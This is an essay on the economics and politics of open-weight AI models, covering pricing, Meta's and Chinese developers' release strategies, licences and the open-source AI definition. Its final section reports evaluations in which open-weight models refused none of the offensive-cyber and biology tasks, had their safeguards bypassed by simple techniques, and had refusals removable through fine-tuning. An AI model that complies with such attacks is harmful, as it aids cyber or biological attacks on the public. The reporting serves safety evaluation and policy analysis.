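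Ability does not seem to fully explain why open models are used less than closed ones. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models received 63 to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. They suggest the effort and expense of switching, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons, but could not measure each one's effect. Habit may matter too. In the Azure data, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several relied on one for over 90% of their work.

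Estimates of how strongly customers respond to price vary with what researchers compare. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, compares different models and associates a 10% lower price with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. The study takes this as a sign that closed developers can still charge high prices for important work. But better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which can hide customers' sensitivity to price. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model and found that a 10% lower price was associated with slightly over 10% more use.

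Customers can also divide a job between models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, estimated that building a web browser would cost a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with a combination of Cursor's own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*. Cursor has an interest in promoting Composer, but the method works just as well with open models. Semafor reports that some customers save up to 95% by using highly capable models only for complex tasks and cheaper open ones for most of the rest. The closed developer keeps the customer but loses much of the work, and this loss does not appear in its list prices.

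### The objection that power lies in computing

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. Building models and running them at scale takes computing power, data, labour and software tools, and a few large companies control much of these. NTIA had similar doubts. Price competition supports part of the objection. Competition between hosts can push the price of an open model down to the hosts' cost, c, but c already includes the profits of chipmakers and cloud companies.

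Another weakness is that free weights do not put a rival's assistant in front of people who simply open ChatGPT or use the assistant that came with their office software. Nagle and Yue studied models sold through APIs and left out chatbot subscriptions, so their results provide little evidence about these users.

One reply is that running a model takes far less computing than training it. The 90 hosts on OpenRouter include specialists such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras, so customers do not have to depend on the three largest cloud companies. These specialists still need chips and electricity, but they can enter the market without paying to train a leading model. Another reply is that removing one source of market power helps even if others remain. A startup that must rent computing from a powerful cloud company is better off if it does not also have to rent the model from a powerful developer.

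Low prices can also be a sign of market power. Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, describes an industry view that OpenAI used its scale and infrastructure to cut prices in July, in order to raise barriers to entry and squeeze rivals that depend on other companies' computing. On this view, prices could rise again once those rivals left. Open weights offer some protection because a new host could enter the market without paying for training, but only if it could get chips at a reasonable price.

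Free weights can affect competition by lowering prices and improving terms for businesses that buy models. Critics are right, though, that free weights leave the biggest concentrations of power in place, and the same few companies may still own most of the computing.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

An open model constrains prices less as closed models improve, because buyers would pay more to use the latest closed model instead (V rises). Continued pressure on prices therefore depends on a steady supply of new open models, most of which now come from China. Meta was once the leading American supplier, but it released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model in July 2026 (Axios, *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*, 2026).

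Chinese developers have begun to raise their prices. Huxiu reports that K3's output price is more than three and a half times that of the previous generation, and that DeepSeek warned of large increases. According to Xinhua, DeepSeek announced in August that it would charge twice as much during the Chinese working day as at other times. Other hosts can undercut these prices only if the licence lets them. BestHub links stricter Chinese licences to cloud companies that had used open models to offer coding subscriptions far below the developers' own prices. Competition among hosts benefits customers, but it can take away the income a developer needs to train its next model.

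It is unclear who will keep paying for that training. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to estimate that the short-term benefits of being more open cover less than half of developers' costs. Developers must therefore be counting on longer-term gains, which they could reassess at any time. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that volunteers can contribute labour to open-source software, but training a model also requires expensive hardware and energy. Artzi adds that if Chinese developers have relied on distillation, meaning that they trained their models on the outputs of closed ones, then closed developers have been paying part of the cost. Open models would then be less independent of the companies they are supposed to constrain.

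The Chinese developers compete with one another. According to Tunguz, MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek as the leading open models on OpenRouter, and releases from Alibaba, Tencent and others then changed the order again. If one developer stopped publishing weights or raised its prices, customers could switch to the others.

A political decision could affect all the leading Chinese open models at once. Beijing could stop its developers from publishing their best weights, or Washington could bar American companies from using them. American hosts could keep running their existing copies after a Chinese ban on publication, but perhaps not after an American ban on use. Buyers in the United States would then depend on American open models, which lag further behind the best closed models than the leading Chinese ones do. Closed developers would have more room to raise prices, especially for difficult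 work, where a few months of progress matter most.

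## Why large companies give models away

Other hosts can undercut a developer that publishes its weights, so most companies that publish them expect to earn their money from something else. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing, and Meta sells advertising, and all four can gain when models are cheap. Users benefit whatever the motive, but the supply of free models depends on these companies' other businesses. Meta withheld the weights of its best model in April 2026, then published those of a newer one in October.

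### Making a complement cheap

Complements are products that people use together, such as flights and hotels. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there. In *Strategy Letter V*, Spolsky (2002), a former Microsoft manager, applied this textbook idea to software, arguing that a company should try to make its products' complements as cheap as possible. Microsoft had licensed its operating system to many makers of personal computers. Competition among them made computers cheaper, and more people bought Microsoft's software.

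Joel Spolsky wrote on his website, Joel on Software, in 2002 that most companies spending heavily on open-source software did so because "it's a good business strategy for them". IBM, for example, paid programmers to improve free business software because it sold the consulting that customers needed to use that software. In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern writes that Spolsky probably got the idea from Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's 1999 book *Information Rules*, and defines the strategy as "make yourself a monopoly by growing the markets around you".

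Suppose a buyer will pay up to $10 for a service that needs a model and some computing, and the computing costs its seller $3 to supply. If the model costs $6, the seller can charge at most $4 for the computing, for a profit of $1. If the model is free, the seller can charge up to $10, for a profit of $7, though competition from other sellers may keep the price lower.

| Situation | Model | Computing | Buyer pays | Profit on computing |
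|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model costs 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Model is free, no rival in computing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Model is free, a rival sells computing at 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

If the seller of computing has no rival, it keeps the whole saving of 6 and the buyer is no better off. If a rival charges 5, the buyer gets 5 of the 6. A free model also brings in new customers, because someone who would pay at most 7 for the service will buy it at 5 but not at 10.

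The example leaves out the cost of training the model. The company that gives it away pays that whole cost, while every seller of computing shares the extra demand. A company with 10% of computing sales gets roughly 10% of the benefit, so the strategy suits companies that already have a large share of the complementary market. The strategy fails if competition has pushed the price of computing down to cost, because extra sales then bring no profit.

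A company can also make the wrong product cheap. Spolsky's example was Sun, which sold computers but promoted Java, a programming language designed to let the same program run on any computer. Java made it easier for Sun's customers to switch to another company's computers.

### Chips, cloud computing and advertising

Nvidia comes closest to the seller in the example. It dominates the market for AI chips, so it gets much of the extra demand when more people run models. It publishes its own open-weight family, Nemotron, and signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions. *Why Nvidia Is Trying To Develop The World's Best Open-Source AI Models*, an August 2026 report in The Information, describes its ambition for open models. Open models also widen Nvidia's range of customers to include small firms that host them. These firms can't bargain as hard as the largest cloud companies, which buy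 far more chips, and they can't design their own chips as Google and Amazon do.

Nvidia faces some of the same risk that Sun did, because anyone can adapt an open model to run on a competitor's chips. Meta's latest open-weight model comes with optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple and Intel as well as Nvidia.

Microsoft and Amazon have mixed interests in open models. Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* argues that the cloud has reversed Microsoft's old strategy, because companies that rent out hardware now gain from cheap software. Both companies distribute Meta's open weights through their clouds, and Amazon has its own open-weight model, Ergo. But Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, and both resell those companies' closed models. Cheap open models bring them more computing customers but threaten the value of their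 investments. They probably gain most from offering every popular model, open or closed, and have less reason than Nvidia to want open models to beat closed ones.

Meta's reasons are less obvious, since it has not traditionally sold chips or cloud computing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained them in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its income as it would for a closed developer. He also complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If Llama became "the industry standard", as he put it (quoted in Fortune, 2025), outside developers would improve it and chipmakers would tune their products to it. Meta had already saved money by publishing its server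 designs, which suppliers then adopted.

Giving the model away was mainly a way for Meta to make its own inputs cheaper and avoid a powerful supplier. Cheap AI could also help its advertising business by giving people more to look at on Facebook and Instagram and making ads cheaper to produce. Zuckerberg tends not to stress this. PPC Land points out that his 6,500-word essay of August 2026 never mentions advertising, which had brought Meta $59.36 billion in a quarter.

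### Meta's record from Llama to Muse

Meta first offered Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. In July 2023, Meta published Llama 2 on terms that let most businesses use it, and it continued to release new versions through Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the Llama models gave Meta influence over the industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

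Governments also came to rely on Llama. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 50 language-model projects in the index, 23 were known to build on an existing open-weight model. Some used several, for a total of 36 uses, 14 of them of Llama. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT are based on Llama.

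By July 2025, Zuckerberg had begun to qualify his position, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Llama 4 had disappointed many users. Meta had also just hired Alexandr Wang to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a deal that Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* values at $14 billion.

The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. The change worried developers who had built on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), also published on 8 April, reported that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would include new open models.

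Consensus Drift quotes Wang as saying after internal safety reviews that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Meta published the results in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would substantially help people make or use chemical or biological weapons, so it rated the model "high risk" in that area. The model scored well above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

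Meta lowered Muse Spark's rating to "moderate or lower" by making the service refuse dangerous requests, adding ways to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring users' long-term behaviour. Only the refusals trained into the model would survive publication of the weights, and Meta had not tested how easily users could remove them. It left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". Meta's evidence that Muse Spark was acceptable as a service therefore could not justify publishing the weights.

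In the same report, however, Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the practical steps in an attack. The strongest open model matched Muse Spark's score of 92 for carrying out an operation. It scored 56 to Muse Spark's 50 on biological threats and 53 to Muse Spark's 67 on chemical threats. Some of the ability that worried Meta was therefore already public, although the other two open models scored much lower.

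Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the weights private. The Decoder pointed to Meta's enormous spending on infrastructure and staff. On 9 July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, and began selling access through its own API. A free release could then undercut its income, contrary to what Zuckerberg had written in 2024. Safety could still have been the deciding reason. In its evaluation of the new version, Meta (2026) could not rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity either, before safeguards were applied.

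Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It is small enough to run on a computer with a single consumer graphics chip (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Zuckerberg published his essay the same day and asked for lower US barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026).

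Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* makes a political case for wide access. Zuckerberg argues that a superintelligent lawyer would give one person an unfair advantage in court, but would make justice fairer than it is now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where he expects widely available AI to help defenders fix every system. The analogy works less well for biological weapons, because defenders cannot protect human bodies as quickly as they can patch software. Zuckerberg also describes a commercial plan in which billions of people would get free versions and those who wanted more computing would bid for it in an auction. Meta would then be a seller of computing too, as in the worked example.

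On 15 October Meta published the weights of a much larger model, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) had reported in August that Meta would release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, a successor to the models it had kept closed.

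Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and found that it met the company's thresholds for release. In April, Meta had promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) to apply the same standards to open and closed models. The October announcement does not mention any test of whether users could remove the extra training, the gap that mattered most for the original Muse Spark. Axios also reports that Zuckerberg promised an independent board the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, which may give outsiders more say.

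### Chinese developers and the Chinese state

Chinese developers publish weights for different reasons. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage. He said publishing research earned his company respect and helped it attract talent. Alibaba's motive is closer to Spolsky's model. It runs a large cloud business, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said the company makes money when people rent computing to run its free Qwen models.

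Open weights also help Chinese companies reach customers abroad. Many American firms would hesitate to send confidential data to a service in China, but they can run a Chinese model on their own computers or rent it from an American host. US export controls limit the supply of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese developer may not have the computing power to serve every customer itself. Moonshot ran short of computing power within days of unveiling Kimi K3.

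The Chinese government wants AI to spread through the economy and Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source development as part of a drive to use AI across industry. A month earlier, it published a plan for global AI governance that promoted open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. When foreign developers build on Chinese models, China also gains influence over the tools and standards they use.

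This influence is growing from a small base. According to Consensus Drift, only one state-backed project abroad was built on Qwen before 2025, and four more followed in 2025, one each quarter. Two of the new projects were in Thailand, one was in Uganda, and one was K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates. Qwen still accounted for only five of the 36 uses in the index.

Beijing may want as many people as possible to use Chinese models, but their developers need income to train the next ones. That need helps explain the higher prices and stricter licences of 2026. Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba, too, is signalling a more closed approach. Beijing could also turn against open release if it came to see the best weights as a military asset.

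### Opening first and closing later

Other AI companies stopped publishing their best models before Meta did. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but sold GPT-3 only as a service from 2020. The French company Mistral became known for its free weights in 2023, then released a closed flagship model, Mistral Large, in early 2024.

All three companies later published weights again. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 that December. Competition from Chinese models probably encouraged them to do so, judging by Zuckerberg's own appeal. A company that stops releasing weights while others offer good free models risks losing developers, so stopping is safest when it has no strong open competitor.

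Google's Android shows how a company can give software away and still keep control. The phone operating system's core code is free, which lowered costs for phone makers, but Google's market power came from the apps and services around it. Phone makers needed Google's app store, which was not free software. Google barred makers that wanted its apps from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for making phone makers install its search app and browser in order to get the store. The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022.

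The comparison with AI is limited because an open-weight model keeps working without its developer, whereas a phone without the app store was hard to sell. The parallel would be closer if a developer published a model but offered the best tools for running it, or access to an essential app, only to companies that accepted its conditions.

### Where the savings and the power go

Commentators disagree about what Meta's motives imply. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) accepts the case for open AI but calls Zuckerberg the last person to trust with delivering it. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, cite a critic who thinks only Meta gains if everyone uses systems it designed, even open ones. The critic overstates this, since a startup that gets a good model for free also gains, but is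 right that a company can gain power from a product it gives away.

In the hopeful view, free models let buyers keep most of the savings and new firms compete, while the releasing company's profit pays for the training. The sceptical view is that the savings go to whoever controls chips, cloud computing or distribution. Companies that sell only models would then lose income, and might have to merge with one of the giants or rely on its investment. Both views can be true if buyers save on models while the companies hosting those models pay high prices for scarce chips.

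Competition authorities could look at who keeps the savings from free models. If the price of the finished AI service falls by about as much as the price of the model, buyers are getting the benefit. If cloud or chip companies raise their margins instead, market power has probably moved to them. Margins can also rise because chips are scarce, so it would help to compare places or periods with similar shortages but different numbers of suppliers.

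Another sign is whether users can choose which products they use with a model, such as cloud platforms and chips. Muse Spark Open supports the hopeful view so far, because seven API platforms offered it at launch and it runs on chips from four companies. The sceptical view would be stronger if Meta gave one cloud company early access, or if new versions worked properly only with Meta's own services.

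Ordinary rules against predatory pricing are a poor fit for models that are given away. American courts usually ask whether a firm priced below cost and could later recover its losses by charging more. A developer can't easily charge more for weights it has already given away, because others can keep offering them, but it may recover the money by selling chips, computing or advertising. Authorities that look only at the market for models could miss this. Banning free models would be a poor remedy, since buyers would lose the savings at once. Authorities would do better to watch for tying and exclusive deals in the complementary markets, and to give little weight to companies' nonbinding promises of future openness.

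The projects built on Llama are a test of how much harm a withdrawal does. Dependence on any one company is a modest problem if they can move to Muse Spark Open, Qwen or Mistral with little work or expense. But if they stay on ageing versions of Llama or spend heavily on training from scratch, Khan's warning about companies that open first and close later applies to open weights too.

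## What each side means by "open"

Governments that built language models on Llama can keep its weights, but they can't repeat Meta's training because Meta did not publish the training data or code. Competition depends on the weights, data, code and licence, while misuse depends almost entirely on the weights. Some kinds of openness can therefore help new firms at little risk, and some releases that look open help them less than expected.

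### What a developer can release

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, object to calling an AI system simply open or closed. They divide a system into eight parts, from the chips to the people who build it, and argue that each can be more or less open. They criticise NTIA's 2024 report for focusing almost entirely on the weights.

A developer that publishes a model can release or withhold six main things: the weights, the inference code that runs the model, the training code that produced it, the training data, documentation such as technical reports and test results, and a licence that sets the legal terms.

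| Item | What a rival firm can do with it | What a malicious user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Host, adapt and sell the model without paying to train it | Run the model unobserved, remove its refusals, pass on copies |
| Inference code | Run the model correctly and cut the cost of serving it | Run the model, given the weights |
| Training code | Repeat or improve the training, given data and chips | Little without a great deal of computing power |
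| Training data | Train a successor, find and fix faults | Usually little, unless the data are themselves private, illegal or dangerous |
| Documentation | Judge the model, learn from its developer's methods | Look for weak points in safeguards |
| Licence | Do all of this legally, within its terms | Nothing new, since a criminal can ignore it |

Running a model's weights requires inference code, but getting that code is seldom an obstacle. Moonshot AI's download page for K3, *Kimi-K3*, has short instructions for running the model with free programs such as vLLM and SGLang. The hardware is harder to get, because the model's files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most individuals therefore cannot run K3 privately, but a well-funded group could, and smaller models need much less hardware.

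Training data matter far more to a rival developer than to a fraudster. Nobel and colleagues write that models trained on public collections rarely match those trained on carefully chosen private ones. The French developer Mistral would not describe the data behind its open-weight Mistral 7B, citing competition. A fraudster can use the finished model for free and has no use for the trillions of tokens of ordinary text behind it.

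Some datasets are exceptions. A published dataset can expose people's medical records, and a collection of dangerous biological experiments could help someone restore knowledge that a developer had deliberately left out of a model. Investigators also found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. Publishing the dataset had spread the images but had also allowed outsiders to find them.

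Documentation carries a smaller risk of the same kind. People who make deepfakes can adjust their fakes until a published detection program no longer catches them. The messaging service Signal keeps its spam filter private for this reason, although it publishes most of its other code.

In practice, developers mostly release what someone would need to misuse a model and withhold much of what a rival would want. Nobel and colleagues surveyed leading models and found that Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 came with weights and inference code under permissive licences, but without training data or training code. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 were similar, but their weights had more restrictive licences. Of the open-weight models in the survey, only Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B came with training code and some of the training data, which fits Nvidia's interest in selling chips.

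### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

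The developer does not always have to share the data. According to OSI's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, developers must share any data that others may legally copy and pass on. If the data are public or on sale but cannot legally be redistributed, developers must say where to get them. If the data are private, developers must describe them in enough detail that a hospital, for instance, could assemble a matching dataset from its own patients' records.

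Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Google's T5 were among the five that passed. The better-known commercial models Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms.

The definition does not guard against misuse, so a model could meet every requirement and still be dangerous to publish. A licence that forbids work on weapons would not meet the definition, because users must be free to use the system for any purpose. OSI treats safety as a separate matter for governments and others to settle.

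### The quarrel over training data

Critics attacked the definition almost immediately. Their main objections, as given in FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), are that it does not require open training data, that the term "open source" may not suit AI at all, and that stretching the term could make it useless. Many of them see training data as a model's equivalent of source code. OSI counters that people who modify a finished model do not necessarily use the original data, and its volunteers considered the code for training and data processing more important.

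OSI also warns in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that anyone distributing a large dataset across borders must deal with privacy law, copyright, patents and trade secrets. It expects that requiring open-source AI to include all its data would shrink it to a tiny niche, while closed developers kept training on anything the law allowed. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on OSI's own forum, replies that a dataset's size doesn't justify withholding it, since Amazon already hosts Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, for free. That reply works for public web pages, but not for hospital records or for books that a publisher has licensed to one developer.

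Who is right depends on what a rival wants to build. OSI is right that a firm can adapt a model for legal research without the original training data. A firm that wants to train a better model from scratch needs much more, including the data itself, which a description of a private dataset does not provide. The critics' rule would help that firm more, but few commercial developers would follow it.

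The dispute was still unresolved at the end of 2026. A report from OSI's 2025 events, *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, summarises the requirement as the complete training data, but keeps the exception allowing detailed information where the data can't be distributed. FOSS Force reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unpersuaded after a year. OSI held its first "Open Source AI Salons" in 2026, according to *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026). In December, its website still listed version 1.0 as the definition.

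Leading developers don't meet even OSI's compromise definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe OSI asks for. Fuller releases are possible. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code, though it had no commercial lead to protect. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) said the definition was valuable mainly because it made clear what is not open-source AI, and so far that has been its main use.

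### Why the FTC says "open weights"

The FTC avoided this dispute by choosing a narrower term. In the speech to startup founders, three months before OSI published its definition, Khan said that the meaning of "open source" in software "does not translate neatly to AI" and that, as a starting point, the FTC would refer to "open-weights models" instead. Anyone can check whether a model's weights are public by looking for the files.

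The term "open-weight" doesn't cover a model's data or licence, which is why Khan had to warn separately about restrictive terms. It suits the misuse argument better, because the weights are what matter most to a malicious user. "Open-weight models" therefore describes the whole problem for a safety researcher but only part of the remedy for a competition official.

Companies can exploit the looser term. Nobel and colleagues accuse Meta of "openwashing", or claiming more openness than it provides, because it called Llama open source while withholding the data and limiting use of the weights. The label can also bring legal benefits, such as lighter duties under the EU's AI Act. Moonshot has been more careful. Willison notes that it consistently calls K3 "open weight" and does not call the licence open source.

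### Two licences from 2026

DeepSeek released its V4-Pro and V4-Flash models under the permissive MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage, Deepseek*. The licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A cloud company of any size can therefore host V4-Pro and charge less than DeepSeek does.

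Moonshot AI's earlier *Modified MIT License* (2025), used for Kimi K2, reproduces the MIT permissions. Willison explains that the main change was a requirement to display the name "Kimi K2" in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. K3's licence keeps that requirement under the new name and adds the $20 million revenue limit for hosts, which matters more to competitors than the display requirement.

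This second condition covers more than hosting. If a company or any of its affiliates sells access to models and their combined revenue exceeds the limit, the company needs Moonshot's agreement to use K3 "for any commercial purpose". A large cloud company would need permission even to use K3 in its own shopping assistant. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot or its certified partners.

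A startup that builds a legal research tool on K3 can sell the tool without a special agreement, because building the model into particular features of a product does not count as selling access to the model. A startup that fine-tunes K3 and sells access through an API is also free to do so until it passes $20 million, when it must negotiate with Moonshot, which is now its competitor. The licence lets startups enter the market but gives Moonshot a say over their growth at the point when they would begin to put pressure on prices.

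Llama's licence sets a much higher threshold. Nobel and colleagues report that companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a licence. That excludes only a few very large companies, which can afford to train their own models, so it does far less harm to startups. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, finds that open-weight licences are increasingly customised, with branding requirements and limits on commercial use or volume, so a competition authority would have to read each one.

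The difference between the DeepSeek and Moonshot licences doesn't matter to a criminal. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no terms about misuse, and Moonshot's licence for K3 requires only that users obey the law, which they already had to do. Llama comes with a list of forbidden uses, but Meta cannot see who breaks the rules on a private computer. Such a list may influence reputable hosts and companies with lawyers, but they are unlikely to be planning an attack.

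K3's licence could still affect misuse indirectly. Few people can run a model that large, so many would have to rent it from a host. Moonshot could use its agreements with large hosts to require them to monitor customers. The public licence doesn't require this, and small hosts don't need an agreement.

The agreements also give governments a way to intervene. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that Washington could more easily block a contract between an American host and Moonshot than stop people from using weights that anyone can download without a contract. Blocking the contract would remove a lawful supplier from the market, but existing private copies would still work.

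DeepSeek's MIT licence is clearly better for competition among hosts, but it gives rivals only what DeepSeek chooses to publish. R1 also had a permissive licence, and DeepSeek explicitly allowed others to train new models on R1's outputs. A rival could copy many of R1's abilities by distillation, but could not repeat the process that produced it without the original data and training code.

### Helping competition without releasing more weights

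Governments can open other parts of AI, such as training data, at much lower risk. Nobel and colleagues suggest that US agencies prepare scientific archives and public health records for training and give noncommercial developers preferential access. Someone would have to screen the data for personal details and dangerous material. Once screened, the data would help new developers without giving anyone a finished model to misuse.

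Shared technical standards make it easier to change suppliers. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which OpenAI and Google have also adopted, gives models a common way to connect to outside data and tools, so a business can replace one model with another without rebuilding every connection. The standard works with closed models, whose developers can still monitor use and close accounts. But it depends on large companies continuing to support it, and Nobel and colleagues warn that such companies have abandoned open interfaces before, once their market position was secure.

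Fairer licences would add little risk of misuse where the weights are already public. A competition authority could object to terms that let a developer block its competitors' growth, but accept a requirement to display the model's name. It should be careful with terms that only raise money, because a developer that could not charge large hosting companies might stop publishing weights.

Better documentation would help buyers compare models and let outside researchers find faults, but American liability law may discourage it. Nobel and colleagues argue that a developer who publishes weights "as is" can say it had no control over what users did next, while one who publishes its safety tests may give evidence to people who sue it. The law would then favour publishing weights, which is harder to reverse, over publishing safety tests. They propose legal protection for useful disclosures. Governments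 could also demand documentation and compatible interfaces when they buy AI systems.

None of these measures puts as much pressure on prices as a strong model that anyone can host. Better data help only firms that can afford to train models, and a common interface makes it easier to switch suppliers but doesn't add new ones. If a government restricted the weights of the most dangerous models, these measures could offset part of the loss to competition, but most startups would still have to rent a model of that ability from its developer.

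## How released weights could lead to mass harm, and what tests have measured

Keeping the most dangerous weights private would put startups at some disadvantage, so the case for restriction depends on how likely a published model is to contribute to a catastrophe. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. By late 2026 the best open-weight models could break into small simulated company networks without human help, and their safeguards seldom hindered them. There are fewer studies of biological weapons, their results are mixed, and most of them tested closed models. Nobody has publicly documented an attack of either kind that caused mass harm and depended on an open-weight model.

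### From a download to a catastrophe

Several things have to go wrong before a published model leads to mass harm. The model must be able to help with a serious attack, and its safeguards must fail to stop it. Somebody must want to carry out the attack and must manage the practical steps that the model can't do for them. Then the defences must fail, whether those are software updates, a company's security staff or a country's hospitals. A rough way to combine these is:

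expected harm per year = N × s × d × L

Expected harm in a year is N × s × d × L, where N is the number of serious attempts, s is the chance that an attempt gets through all its practical steps, d is the chance that defences don't stop it, and L is the damage if they don't. A capable model without working safeguards can raise N by making more people think they could carry out an attack, and it can raise s by helping them. If it triples the attempts and doubles their chance of success, expected harm rises sixfold. But a factor that stays near zero keeps the whole product low, as when someone has perfect written instructions but no way to get the materials.

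Cyberattacks and biological attacks differ most in N and s. Criminal gangs already attack companies for ransom, and states already spy on one another, so they would use a cheaper tool at once. Nearly every step of a cyberattack also happens on computers, where an AI agent can carry it out. Few groups have ever tried to kill large numbers of people with germs, and those who try must obtain materials and do laboratory work by hand. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its release of anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 caused no known infections. Two years later the cult killed 13 people with sarin, a nerve agent. Safety researchers worry about a tool that supplies the missing skill because the case shows that some groups do attempt such attacks and that a lack of skill can stop them.

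### How well safeguards hold

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, but in several recent tests the testers did not need to. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), on offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

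Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did have some safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have had similar results with other Chinese open-weight models.

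Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found weaknesses in every system it has examined. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. After release, a developer can keep making a model harder to jailbreak only if the model is closed.

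### The lag in cyberattack skills

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was the institute's first public estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which it considered the open models most likely to be in the lead when they were released. For each, it looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

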